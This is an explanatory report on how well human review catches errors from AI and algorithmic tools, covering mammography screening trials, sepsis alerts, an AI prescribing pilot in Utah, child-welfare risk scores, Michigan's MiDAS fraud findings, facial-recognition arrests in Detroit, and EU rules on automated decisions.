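This AI would have been unreliable as the sole decider. It gave 3,800 women a score of 10, and at most 420 of them had a cancer that anyone has since found, so recalling all of them would have meant at least 3,380 false alarms. The radiologists recalled fewer than a third as many women in total. Even among women in the top 1%, whom they were instructed to recall unless the alarm was obviously false, they recalled only 39%.

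The AI was bad at deciding whom to recall but good at sorting mammograms, which was the task the protocol gave it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the same version on past mammograms from Norway. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 87% received a score of 10, as did 45% of the interval cancers.

The trial took place in one country with one make of mammography machine, and most of its 16 radiologists were experienced. The radiologists also knew which group each mammogram belonged to. A radiologist who is the only reader of a mammogram may look harder than one who knows a colleague will also read it, and the trial could not separate that effect from the AI's.

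### The German study

PRAIM, a study of 12 German screening sites, kept two radiologists for every woman and used the AI differently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist who used the AI.

The AI sorted mammograms into three groups. It tagged about 57% as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It set aside about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but did not tell the radiologist at that point. It gave no opinion on the rest, which makes it a deferring AI.

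Scans in the highly suspicious group could trigger what Eisemann and colleagues call the safety net. A radiologist first read the mammogram without help and recorded a verdict. If the verdict was "unsuspicious" but the AI had put the scan in the highly suspicious group, an alert outlined the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. If either of the two radiologists found a scan suspicious, it went to a consensus conference, where at least those two and a head radiologist decided whether to recall the woman.

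Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The consensus conferences recalled 541 of the women concerned, of whom 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the AI group. An alert appeared about once in 117 mammograms, whereas the old software made nearly three marks on each woman's images.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably a slight overstatement, because the other radiologist might have spotted some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

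Conversely, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the AI had tagged as normal. Finding them took 1,905 recalls, or about 95 for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the tag had been final and no radiologist had read those mammograms, the recall rate would have been 15% below that of ordinary double reading instead of 2.5% below. The gain in cancers found would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

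A screening programme might find that trade attractive, but the 20 is a minimum. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. They may have read the tagged images faster because those images were easier, or because the tag reassured them. If the tag reassured them, a careful reader without it would have found more than 20.

PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. They could see the "normal" tags before choosing, and some read the tagged mammograms with the AI software, then switched to their old viewer for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and reweight the data to make the groups comparable, which changed the results considerably. In MASAI, radiologists instead rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

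| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, reweighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, reweighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The researchers tested the method on a sham comparison in which the AI could have had no effect. The difference was only 0.8%, though with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. The safety-net counts are also reassuring because they don't depend on the reweighting. Those 204 cancers come to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000.

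More than half of that gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. The estimated rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. PRAIM had no data on interval cancers when it was published, and some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

### Better software or better rules?

| | Older CAD | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
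| What the AI does | marks spots on the image | decides whether one or two people read | tags easy scans, alerts on disagreement |
| How often it asks for more attention | 2.8 marks per woman in one test | second reader for 7% of women | one alert per 117 women |
| Cancers found | up 19.5% in one early study, no clear gain in a later one | up 29% | up 17.6% |
| Recalls | up | up 8%, possibly by chance | down 2.5%, possibly by chance |

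No trial has tested the old software under the new rules or the new software under the old rules, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the software and how much from the rules, though a few comparisons help.

The rules seem to matter a good deal among systems of the same generation. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and Eisemann and colleagues report that this found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement from the same study, in which two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results and the AI could send further cases to the consensus conference. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from its different software or from letting radiologists see the AI's scores and marks as they read. They wanted the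 scores to bias the radiologists, making them slower to recall women at low risk and slower to dismiss those at high risk.

Improving the software further may help less than expected. The Norwegian comparison also tested a newer version of MASAI's AI. It gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but still gave it to only about 45% of the interval cancers. The upgrade mostly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding without it. A hospital that looked only at the AI's own accuracy would have seen a clear improvement, even though the AI's errors overlapped with the radiologists' about as much as before on the cases that matter most.

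But the new rules would have been useless with the old software. If CAD's marks had decided who got a second reading, four in five healthy women would still have had one, so the rule would have saved few readings. With CAD, PRAIM's safety net would have interrupted radiologists over most of the scans they had just judged normal. So the better software was probably necessary. Once hospitals had it, the rules determined whether they used it to find more cancers, to save readings, or both.

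### Sepsis alerts

The problem is harder on hospital wards than in mammography, where alerts go to a specialist who is already looking at the image. Many American hospitals use software from the electronic health records company Epic to monitor patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software repeatedly recalculates each patient's risk and can alert staff.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluates the second version of this model in 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. Its AUC was high, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, but performance varied a lot between institutions, and the model produced a great many alerts, most of them false. Hospitals often install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

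How often a sepsis model's alarms are false depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported both. Per hospital stay, the AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of the patients whom the model flagged went on to develop sepsis. Per prediction, the AUC was only 0.62, and about 4% of alerts were true, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A patient who stays a week gets many scores, so a nurse who has to respond to them sees a rate of false alarms much closer to the per-prediction figure.

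If staff spent three minutes on each alert, they would spend 75 minutes for every true one. The study calls this rate probably unsustainable and warns of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms stop paying attention to any alarms.

If that happens, low reliability reduces scrutiny, the opposite of the effect Ferrario and colleagues describe. Suppose the tool raises an alert for 70% of sepsis cases and busy staff act on half of its alerts at random. Only 35% of cases then benefit from the tool. A hospital that had come to rely on the alerts and cut back its routine checks could be worse off than before it bought the software, even though nobody followed a bad recommendation.

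Both studies measured the model's predictions, not how clinicians responded to them, so alert fatigue is a likely consequence rather than an observed one. The false-alarm rate alone would not explain it. In PRAIM, about 91% of the alerts that radiologists saw did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, yet the safety net still seems to have worked. Those alerts were rare and pointed to a place on the image, and a radiologist could resolve one in a couple of minutes. A sepsis alert may concern a patient whom staff checked two hours ago, and examining the patient again may not resolve it.

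The multicentre study recommends that each hospital test the model locally, plan how staff will handle false positives, and silence some of the alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for a patient who has just been examined would remove many unneeded ones, though alerts have to resume before the patient's condition can change much.

### Graded warnings in Nairobi

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 24-hour clinics in Nairobi, designed its own system with alert fatigue in mind. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes its earlier attempts, which began with decision trees that gave reminders for some common conditions. These fixed rules could not handle the variety of patients its clinicians see in a day. An early assistant based on a language model brought some improvements in care. Penda then needed a version that would step in at key moments without tiring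 clinicians with alerts.

AI Consult reviews the clinician's notes during the visit and rates them green, yellow or red. Green means it found no problem. Yellow means there is a possible problem, which the clinician may ignore, and red means there is a serious one, which the clinician has to look at before going on. The clinician makes every decision. This protocol interrupts the clinician only where a mistake would do the most harm, whereas most protocols in medicine treat all warnings alike.

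The study compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without AI Consult, and independent physicians rated a sample of the visits for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Because the raters worked from written records, they may not have been able to tell better care from fuller notes. A clinician warned that a note lacks some detail may examine the patient properly or simply write more. The comparison also can't show how much the grading contributed, since no clinicians received the same warnings without the colours. A useful test would give some clinicians every warning as an interruption and measure how soon they began to click past the red ones.

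### The Utah pilot

In October 2026, Utah began to let an AI prescribe acne treatment on its own, in stages. The company Nolla Health offers the treatment to adults through an app. Patients answer health questions and upload photos of their face, and the AI picks a treatment.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that go on the skin. The app does not cover severe acne. Patients check in weekly, and those who are not improving or who need a medicine that is not applied to the skin go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

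The human checking loosens as the number of patients grows:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first 100 | approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | about 500 | review prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | everyone after that | review a sample each week |

In the first stage of the acne pilot, the AI has only as much influence as the physician allows. From the second stage on, the AI decides, and a review can only correct its decisions afterwards. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that Utah's AI office published in November. The law would define meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, only the pilot's first stage has meaningful review.

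If the physicians find no AI errors among 100 patients, the AI's true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. With a true error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

| Patients without an error | The true error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if the first stage showed no errors, the AI could therefore still give 3 patients in 100 the wrong treatment. That rate may be acceptable for a mild cream, since a patient whose skin gets worse can stop using it. But if a drug could kill one patient in 1,000, even 500 cases without a death would be weak evidence of safety, because a run that long would occur about 61% of the time.

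These limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, 100 reviews that find no errors are compatible with an error rate of 6%. A physician who sees the same photos and patient answers as the AI would miss errors that depend on something the patient did not mention, or that show up only after weeks of treatment.

The physicians are also unlikely to review 100 patients without disagreeing with the AI. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If the physicians disagree with 4%, they should expect about four disagreements in 100 patients, and the chance of none is under 2%. The decision to move on then depends on how serious the disagreements are, which can't be determined by counting patients.

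A physician's agreement also does not show that the treatment was right, because automation bias may lead a physician who sees the AI's choice first to approve a wrong one. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic handles repeat prescriptions, shows why the first stage is worth having. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, over five months, the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. Without their review, about one in eleven of those renewals would have been issued against a physician's judgement.

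The weekly samples in the third stage will usually catch large problems but often miss small ones. If physicians looked at 20 prescriptions a week and 1% were wrong, they would find an error in only about one week in five. If a software update raised the error rate to 20%, they would almost certainly notice within a week.

Other safeguards do not depend on reviewers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts for 12 months and bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. That restriction gives the company a reason to keep checking when errors become rare, which may be hard to sustain, based on the incentive models. The agreement waives only state rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system also needs federal approval as a medical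 device.

The short list of treatments probably protects patients more than any of the reviews do. An AI that chose from it at random would get poor results for many patients but seriously harm very few. The list is the clearest example in medicine of a rule that makes a system tolerable whatever the AI's error rate. It works because both the condition and the treatments are mild, so it offers little guidance for prescribing insulin.

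### Whether human skill lasts

All of these protocols rely on clinicians who can judge a case without the AI, at least when it is wrong, gives no output or is not working. Using the AI every day may weaken that ability.

The best-known evidence comes from Polish colonoscopy clinics, where AI software highlights possible growths on the live video. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors' unaided examinations from before and after their clinics introduced the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

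If the drop reflects lost skill, the loss is large. But the study was observational, so the drop may have other causes. The patients before and after were different people, and the later group may have had fewer adenomas. The clinics may also have become busier, and hurried doctors find less. Or the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

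*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises caution about the result for this sort of reason, but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a report on a trial in Norway, says there is little evidence on whether doctors improve or lose skill. It also notes that studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the large gains in detection found in earlier randomised trials. If those doubts are justified, a clinic that uses AI could be risking its doctors' skills for very little improvement in detection.

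MASAI provides weak evidence in the other direction. After the first 80,000 women, radiologists with AI had found about 20% more cancers than those without, and by the end the figure was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to work with the AI. However, the later women were few enough that chance could explain the increase, and radiologists can get better at using an AI while getting worse without it. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, so a hospital that adopted the protocol and used the time saved for other work would give its radiologists much less practice.

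To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it on similar patients. Until then, a clinic can schedule regular sessions without the AI and monitor the results, much as Cabitza and colleagues recommend. It would have to pool its doctors' results, because even a fall as large as the Polish one could go unnoticed in a single doctor for a long time. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28% of patients will typically be 3 percentage points above or below that in any 200 examinations by chance alone.

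## Public decisions where a person was meant to check the machine

Government agencies have often used computer programs on real families, benefit claimants and suspects before finding out how well their staff could check the results. The programs' errors came from faulty databases, bad assumptions and poor photographs, and were not planted as a test. The agencies' records give some idea of what staff did about them.

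### A child-welfare hotline with a faulty score

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk tool that uses county records about the people in a case, such as their past contact with child welfare, the courts and behavioural health services. The tool predicts whether each child will be reported again and whether each child will be placed outside the home. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, based on the highest risk for any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, but a worker can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

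Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it could treat a family with a long record as one with no record. The fault went unnoticed for some time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how workers respond to wrong scores. They recalculated the correct score for each case and compared it with the one the worker was shown.

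Their data run from January 2015, before the county had the tool, to December 2017. They excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 calls.

| Cases | Share that workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| All cases, before and after the tool | about 45% |
| Correct score calls for a mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
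| Correct score calls for a mandatory label, with the tool | 71% |
| Tool showed a mandatory label | 66% |
| Tool showed a mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Tool showed 11 to 15, correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Tool showed 11 to 15, all other cases | about 30% |

Workers resisted mistaken labels somewhat more than correct ones, but they still investigated most of the families with mistaken labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report how often workers investigated similar families without a label, so we can't tell how many unnecessary visits the mistaken labels caused.

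Workers coped much better with scores that were too low. When the correct score called for a mandatory label, they investigated about the same share of cases whatever score they saw, even if the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low.

This makes the rise from 58% to 71% harder to explain. If the displayed score made no difference in these cases, it can hardly have caused the increase. The tool may have led workers to read the records more carefully in general. The score may also have mattered, with the effect hidden by chance because few scores were badly wrong.

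Besides seeing the score, the workers heard the call and could look up the county records that the tool used, where the correct entries were still visible. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they could not vary any of it to test this. They also ask whether workers who start the job after the tool arrived would do as well.

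This protection could work even if nobody knew the tool was faulty. A worker who read about three earlier investigations could treat a case as serious without realising that the tool had counted none of them. Information the workers would have consulted anyway seems to have protected them here, rather than the scrutiny that Ferrario and colleagues argue low reliability can trigger.

Workers were also well placed to catch this fault, because it produced low scores for families with long records, and a long record is easy to see. If the tool had instead given too little weight to some subtle combination of facts, probably no one would have noticed from the county's records.

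The "correct" score is only a prediction, so a worker who went against a wrong score was not necessarily right about the family. The results of the investigations are somewhat reassuring. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But families whom nobody visited have no such results, so the data cannot show how many children the hotline wrongly passed over.

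Comparing the periods before and after the tool arrived also cannot establish that it helped. *Better Together?* (2025) provides better evidence from a randomised trial elsewhere, in which child-protection workers handling 4,681 cases decided, with or without an algorithm, whom to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The workers did not mechanically follow its predictions, and their discussion notes suggest that the algorithm directed their attention to information it did not cover.

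The trial tested a tool that was presumably working properly, so it provides little evidence about how unreliable a tool can be and still help. Workers and the algorithm together would reportedly do better than the algorithm alone, but that result comes from calculations about what would have happened.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a faulty computer system called MiDAS to look for people who had obtained benefits by fraud. MiDAS may not count as AI in the current sense, but the same question about human checking applies to it. In some cases the program decided on its own that a person had committed fraud, and in others it started the case and passed it to an investigator.

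The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

| | Program alone | Program, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Findings reversed, approximately | 34,200 | 9,900 |

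(An earlier figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, came from a review of only some of the cases.)

The error rate was half as high with investigators, but the agency did not assign cases to the two processes at random, so the difference may come from the cases themselves. The program may have sent investigators the cases with the strongest evidence, or the most complicated ones. The table also covers only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it leaves out anyone an investigator rightly cleared.

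These gaps allow very different accounts of what the investigators did. Suppose that 15 of every 100 people the program suspected had committed fraud, as the reversals of its own findings suggest. If investigators received an ordinary mix of these cases and confirmed all 15 true ones, they would also have confirmed about 12 false ones, since 44% of their findings were wrong. They would then have cleared about 73 of the 85 innocent people. But if the program sent them only its better cases, of which 56% were true, they could have reached the same 44% error rate by approving everything.

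Either way, 44% is far too high for an accusation of fraud. According to an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement concerned quarterly wages that the agency had averaged. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and then claims benefits. Averaging spreads the wages over the whole quarter at $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. An investigator who starts from the same average sees the same apparent fraud. Allegheny's call workers could see the original records behind a score, but a Michigan investigator needed to find out which weeks a person had actually worked.

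The program could also be right that someone had been overpaid but wrong that they had committed fraud. In most of the cases that the final review reversed, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud.

People could also appeal, which triggered a review by a judge, but this rarely happened. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. The agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. A process that waits for the accused to complain will miss many errors if people do not understand the accusation or know how to fight it. The agency stopped letting the program decide fraud cases on its own in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million.

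### How a face match became an arrest

Police submit a photo of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, to facial recognition software. The software searches a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos and returns the most similar faces. Many police departments call the result an investigative lead, which means officers may look into the person but must find other evidence before making an arrest.

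Face recognition software looks for the closest face in its database, whether or not the right person is there. If a thief has never had a mugshot taken, any match from a search of mugshots will be someone else.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft at a Shinola shop that he had not committed. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by his lawyers, and BridgeDetroit, a local news site, describe how the mistake developed. (The ACLU is the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams. The city settled without admitting liability.)

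1. Someone stole from the shop in 2018, and a security camera recorded it.
2. A facial recognition search returned an old photo of Williams, from an expired driving licence, as a possible match.
3. According to the complaint, detectives took no statements from people who had been in the shop and collected no fingerprints or DNA. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit at the time.
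4. A detective put together a line-up of six photos, consisting of Williams's current licence photo and five others.
5. The detective arranged for a security consultant working for Shinola to view the line-up. The consultant had seen the video but had not been present at the theft.
6. The consultant picked Williams, and a magistrate issued a warrant. The lawsuit alleged that the detective had left important facts out of the application.

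The detective, the consultant and the magistrate each nominally checked the software's match. But the line-up mostly repeated the software's work. The software had found a man who resembled the thief in the video, and the consultant, who knew the thief only from that video, then chose the man in the line-up who looked most like the thief. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this kind of procedure a "rigged lineup".

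Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the software's leads are wrong and that witnesses pick the guilty person from a line-up 80% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do, a witness who always picks someone will choose that suspect one time in six, and about 17% of identified suspects will be innocent. But if the innocent suspect is there because of a strong resemblance to the culprit, witnesses might choose that suspect 60% of the time, and about 43% of identified suspects will be innocent. The same kind of error overlap weakened second readers in the clinic, but here the software creates much of it by choosing whom the witness sees.

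A real eyewitness would be a somewhat better check than the consultant, because they would have seen things the camera did not record. But a lookalike could easily fool an eyewitness too.

### Detroit's new rules

Detroit agreed to change its procedures and paid Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The settlement, attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), addresses almost every step that went wrong.

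- **Searches:** police may search only for suspects in certain violent crimes and first-degree home invasions. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on any lead.
- **Line-ups:** police need independent, reliable evidence against a person before putting them in a line-up. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view it, and the line-up may not include the photo that the software found.
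- **Viewing:** an officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time. Witnesses must not learn that facial recognition played a part, and they record how confident they are.
- **Arrests:** a match and a line-up identification together are not enough for an arrest or a warrant request. Two commanding officers must approve either step in writing.
- **Disclosure:** if prosecutors bring charges, they receive the forms from the search.

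Examiners have to record on the forms how many other photos of the same person are in the database. If the database holds five photos of a man and the software returned only one of them, that is a reason to doubt the match.

These rules require a different kind of evidence, such as phone data, DNA or a timeline, rather than more scepticism of the software from detectives. That evidence is less likely to be wrong for the same reason as the software. The agreement also required the police to audit cases back to 2017, and the court can enforce its terms until June 2028.

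### Whether police follow such rules

The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists nine searches between January and 21 December 2025, which produced one lead and no policy violations. But these are the department's own figures, and they cover only searches, whereas the errors in the Williams case came mainly from what detectives did afterwards. With only one lead, the new rules on line-ups and arrests can hardly have been tested.

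The larger change is that Detroit has almost stopped using the software. BridgeDetroit reports that police submitted 115 requests in 2020, made 28 searches in 2024 and made nine in 2025. The department attributes the decline to the new policies. This is the idle-component problem again, because a process in which people rarely consult the AI is well protected from the AI's errors. It is unknown whether the city has lost anything, since the department told BridgeDetroit it has no figures on how often facial recognition led to an arrest or conviction. The department also said it had completed the audit of past cases but did not immediately provide a summary.

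A simple "lead only" rule has a much worse record. Detroit adopted one in 2019, and in February 2023 its police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match. A Washington Post investigation, described in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, found that at least 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. The Post had examined 23 departments with detailed records, according to an extract on Slashdot. Fortune (2025) reports that in most cases police had also not checked basic facts such as alibis.

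The 15 out of 23 is a count of departments, so it does not mean that police broke the rule in 65% of cases. A department that broke the rule once counts the same as one that broke it every week. The Post also needed detailed records, and departments that keep them may differ from those that do not.

Two recent lawsuits allege that police treated a face recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) covers Angela Lipps's complaint about police in North Dakota. She spent six months in jail. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) covers Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. His complaint says that the department's policy treated matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his case and wrote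 that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The court has not yet decided whether Osorio's allegations about the detective are true.

A rule also cannot work if the people meant to apply it do not know that software was involved. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe how Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator had emailed a photo of the suspect to a national mailing list, and someone on the list ran it through facial recognition. The bank told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition. It told two other counties only that someone had "recognized" the woman as a suspect in the first county's case, which made the software's guess look like a human identification backed by another police investigation.

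### What known failures can and cannot tell us

Yu and Wessler list 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that involved facial recognition. In at least seven of them, the match tainted a line-up. The ACLU of Maryland writes that in most known cases, police had received a warning that a match was not enough, but arrested the person anyway.

These cases show how the process fails, but not how often, because nobody has published the total number of arrests that began with a match. Fourteen wrongful arrests would be 1.4% of 1,000 such arrests, but 0.014% of 100,000. The 14 are also only the cases that became public. *Arrested by AI* says that authorities routinely did not tell defendants about the software, so some people may have been wrongly arrested, or even convicted, without learning why police suspected them.

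Successful checks are even harder to see. If a detective receives a match, finds that the person was in another state and drops the lead, there is no lawsuit and probably no news story. A list of wrongful arrests would therefore make even a very good process look bad. Most of these police had received a warning, but this does not prove that warnings are useless, because cases where a warning worked would not be on the list.

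The cases also lack a comparison with police work done without the software, which can lead to wrongful arrests too. The case reports do show that a warning printed on a match does not reliably prevent an arrest.

### Does human oversight legitimise bad tools?

Many governments allow officials to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. Requiring oversight may then do harm, because it gives policymakers "a false sense of security" about adopting the algorithm. It also makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the results, since a human was supposed to catch the errors.

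Green's concern directly challenges Ferrario and colleagues, who treat human review as able to make a poor AI acceptable. Green fears that the promise of review will lead agencies to buy such an AI.

The child-welfare evidence is the best reply to Green's first claim. Allegheny's workers compensated for many wrong scores though no one had told them about the fault, and the workers in the randomised trial achieved better results with an algorithm than without it. Both groups had information that did not come from the algorithm and were free to decide what to do. But these are favourable conditions, and an agency that adopts an algorithm to save money may well cut the staff time that such checking requires.

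Michigan's figures can support either side, depending on the alternative to oversight. Having investigators was probably better than letting the program decide alone, but even the findings they handled were unacceptable if the alternative was not to use the program. Green's argument is strongest when not using the program is a realistic option, because officials may choose the program over the old way of working because they are promised oversight.

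The claim about accountability is harder to test. In Osorio's case, the written policy seems to have made someone more accountable, because his lawyers can point to the rule the detective allegedly broke. But the detective is the one in court, not the software's vendor or the officials who chose to buy it, which is roughly what Green predicts. Detroit's settlement shifts more responsibility to the institution by making the department train its officers, audit old cases and answer to a court.

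An agency could also answer much of Green's objection by testing its oversight before relying on it. It could run the program on old cases with known outcomes, give the results to staff, and count how many of the errors they correct. If staff catch few of them, the agency will know that the oversight rule gives people little protection.

### When a score counts as a decision

Some legal rules depend on how much an automated system influences a decision. For example, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. A company could try to avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision.

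The EU's highest court (the CJEU) dealt with such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave only a broad outline and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

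The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The court reasoned that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

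Where Article 22 applies, it forbids automated decisions unless the person consents, a contract requires them or a law allows them. Even then there must be safeguards, which usually include the right to have a human look at the case and to contest the outcome.

In principle, this test depends on what lenders do with the score. But the EU court did not examine any lending data. It took its description of lenders' behaviour from the German court, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. The EU court also set no figure for how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

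It is also hard to tell how much a score influences the people who follow it. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them after reading the applications alone, the score changed 7 decisions. If they would have refused only 20, it changed 77. The bank appears to follow the score equally closely in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to know what the staff would have decided without the score.

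### The AI Act's test

The EU's AI Act uses a different test. It lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including many in policing, credit scoring and the assessment of public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can escape this category if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The company that supplies the system, called the provider, has to show that it is meant for at least one of four limited roles:

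- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting forms by type;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone reviews it properly;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses their personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or behaviour.

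The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. A program that shows an official the relevant legal provisions may qualify as preparatory, but one that recommends a decision does not, because the Commission assumes that the recommendation plays a decisive role. A provider cannot make a system exempt just by requiring a human to check it, or by splitting it into small parts that each look harmless. The guidelines are still a draft and will not bind courts.

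The provider assesses its own system before selling it, based on the intended purpose stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The authorities can challenge that assessment, and a disclaimer will not help a provider that advertises its system for a high-risk use. But the provider does not have to measure how often the system changes an official's decision.

A paper test has the advantage of applying before anyone is harmed. It also prevents an agency from excusing a risky system by pointing to a reviewer who may approve everything. Software like MiDAS would almost certainly count as high-risk with or without an investigator, because it evaluates people's behaviour to decide about their benefits.

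The test is weaker for tools that influence decisions without recommending anything. Suppose a search program finds documents for officials who handle benefit claims. Its provider may reasonably describe it as preparatory. But if it regularly misses badly scanned medical letters, and busy officials read only what it finds, some people will lose benefits because of it, even though nothing in its stated purpose indicates this risk.

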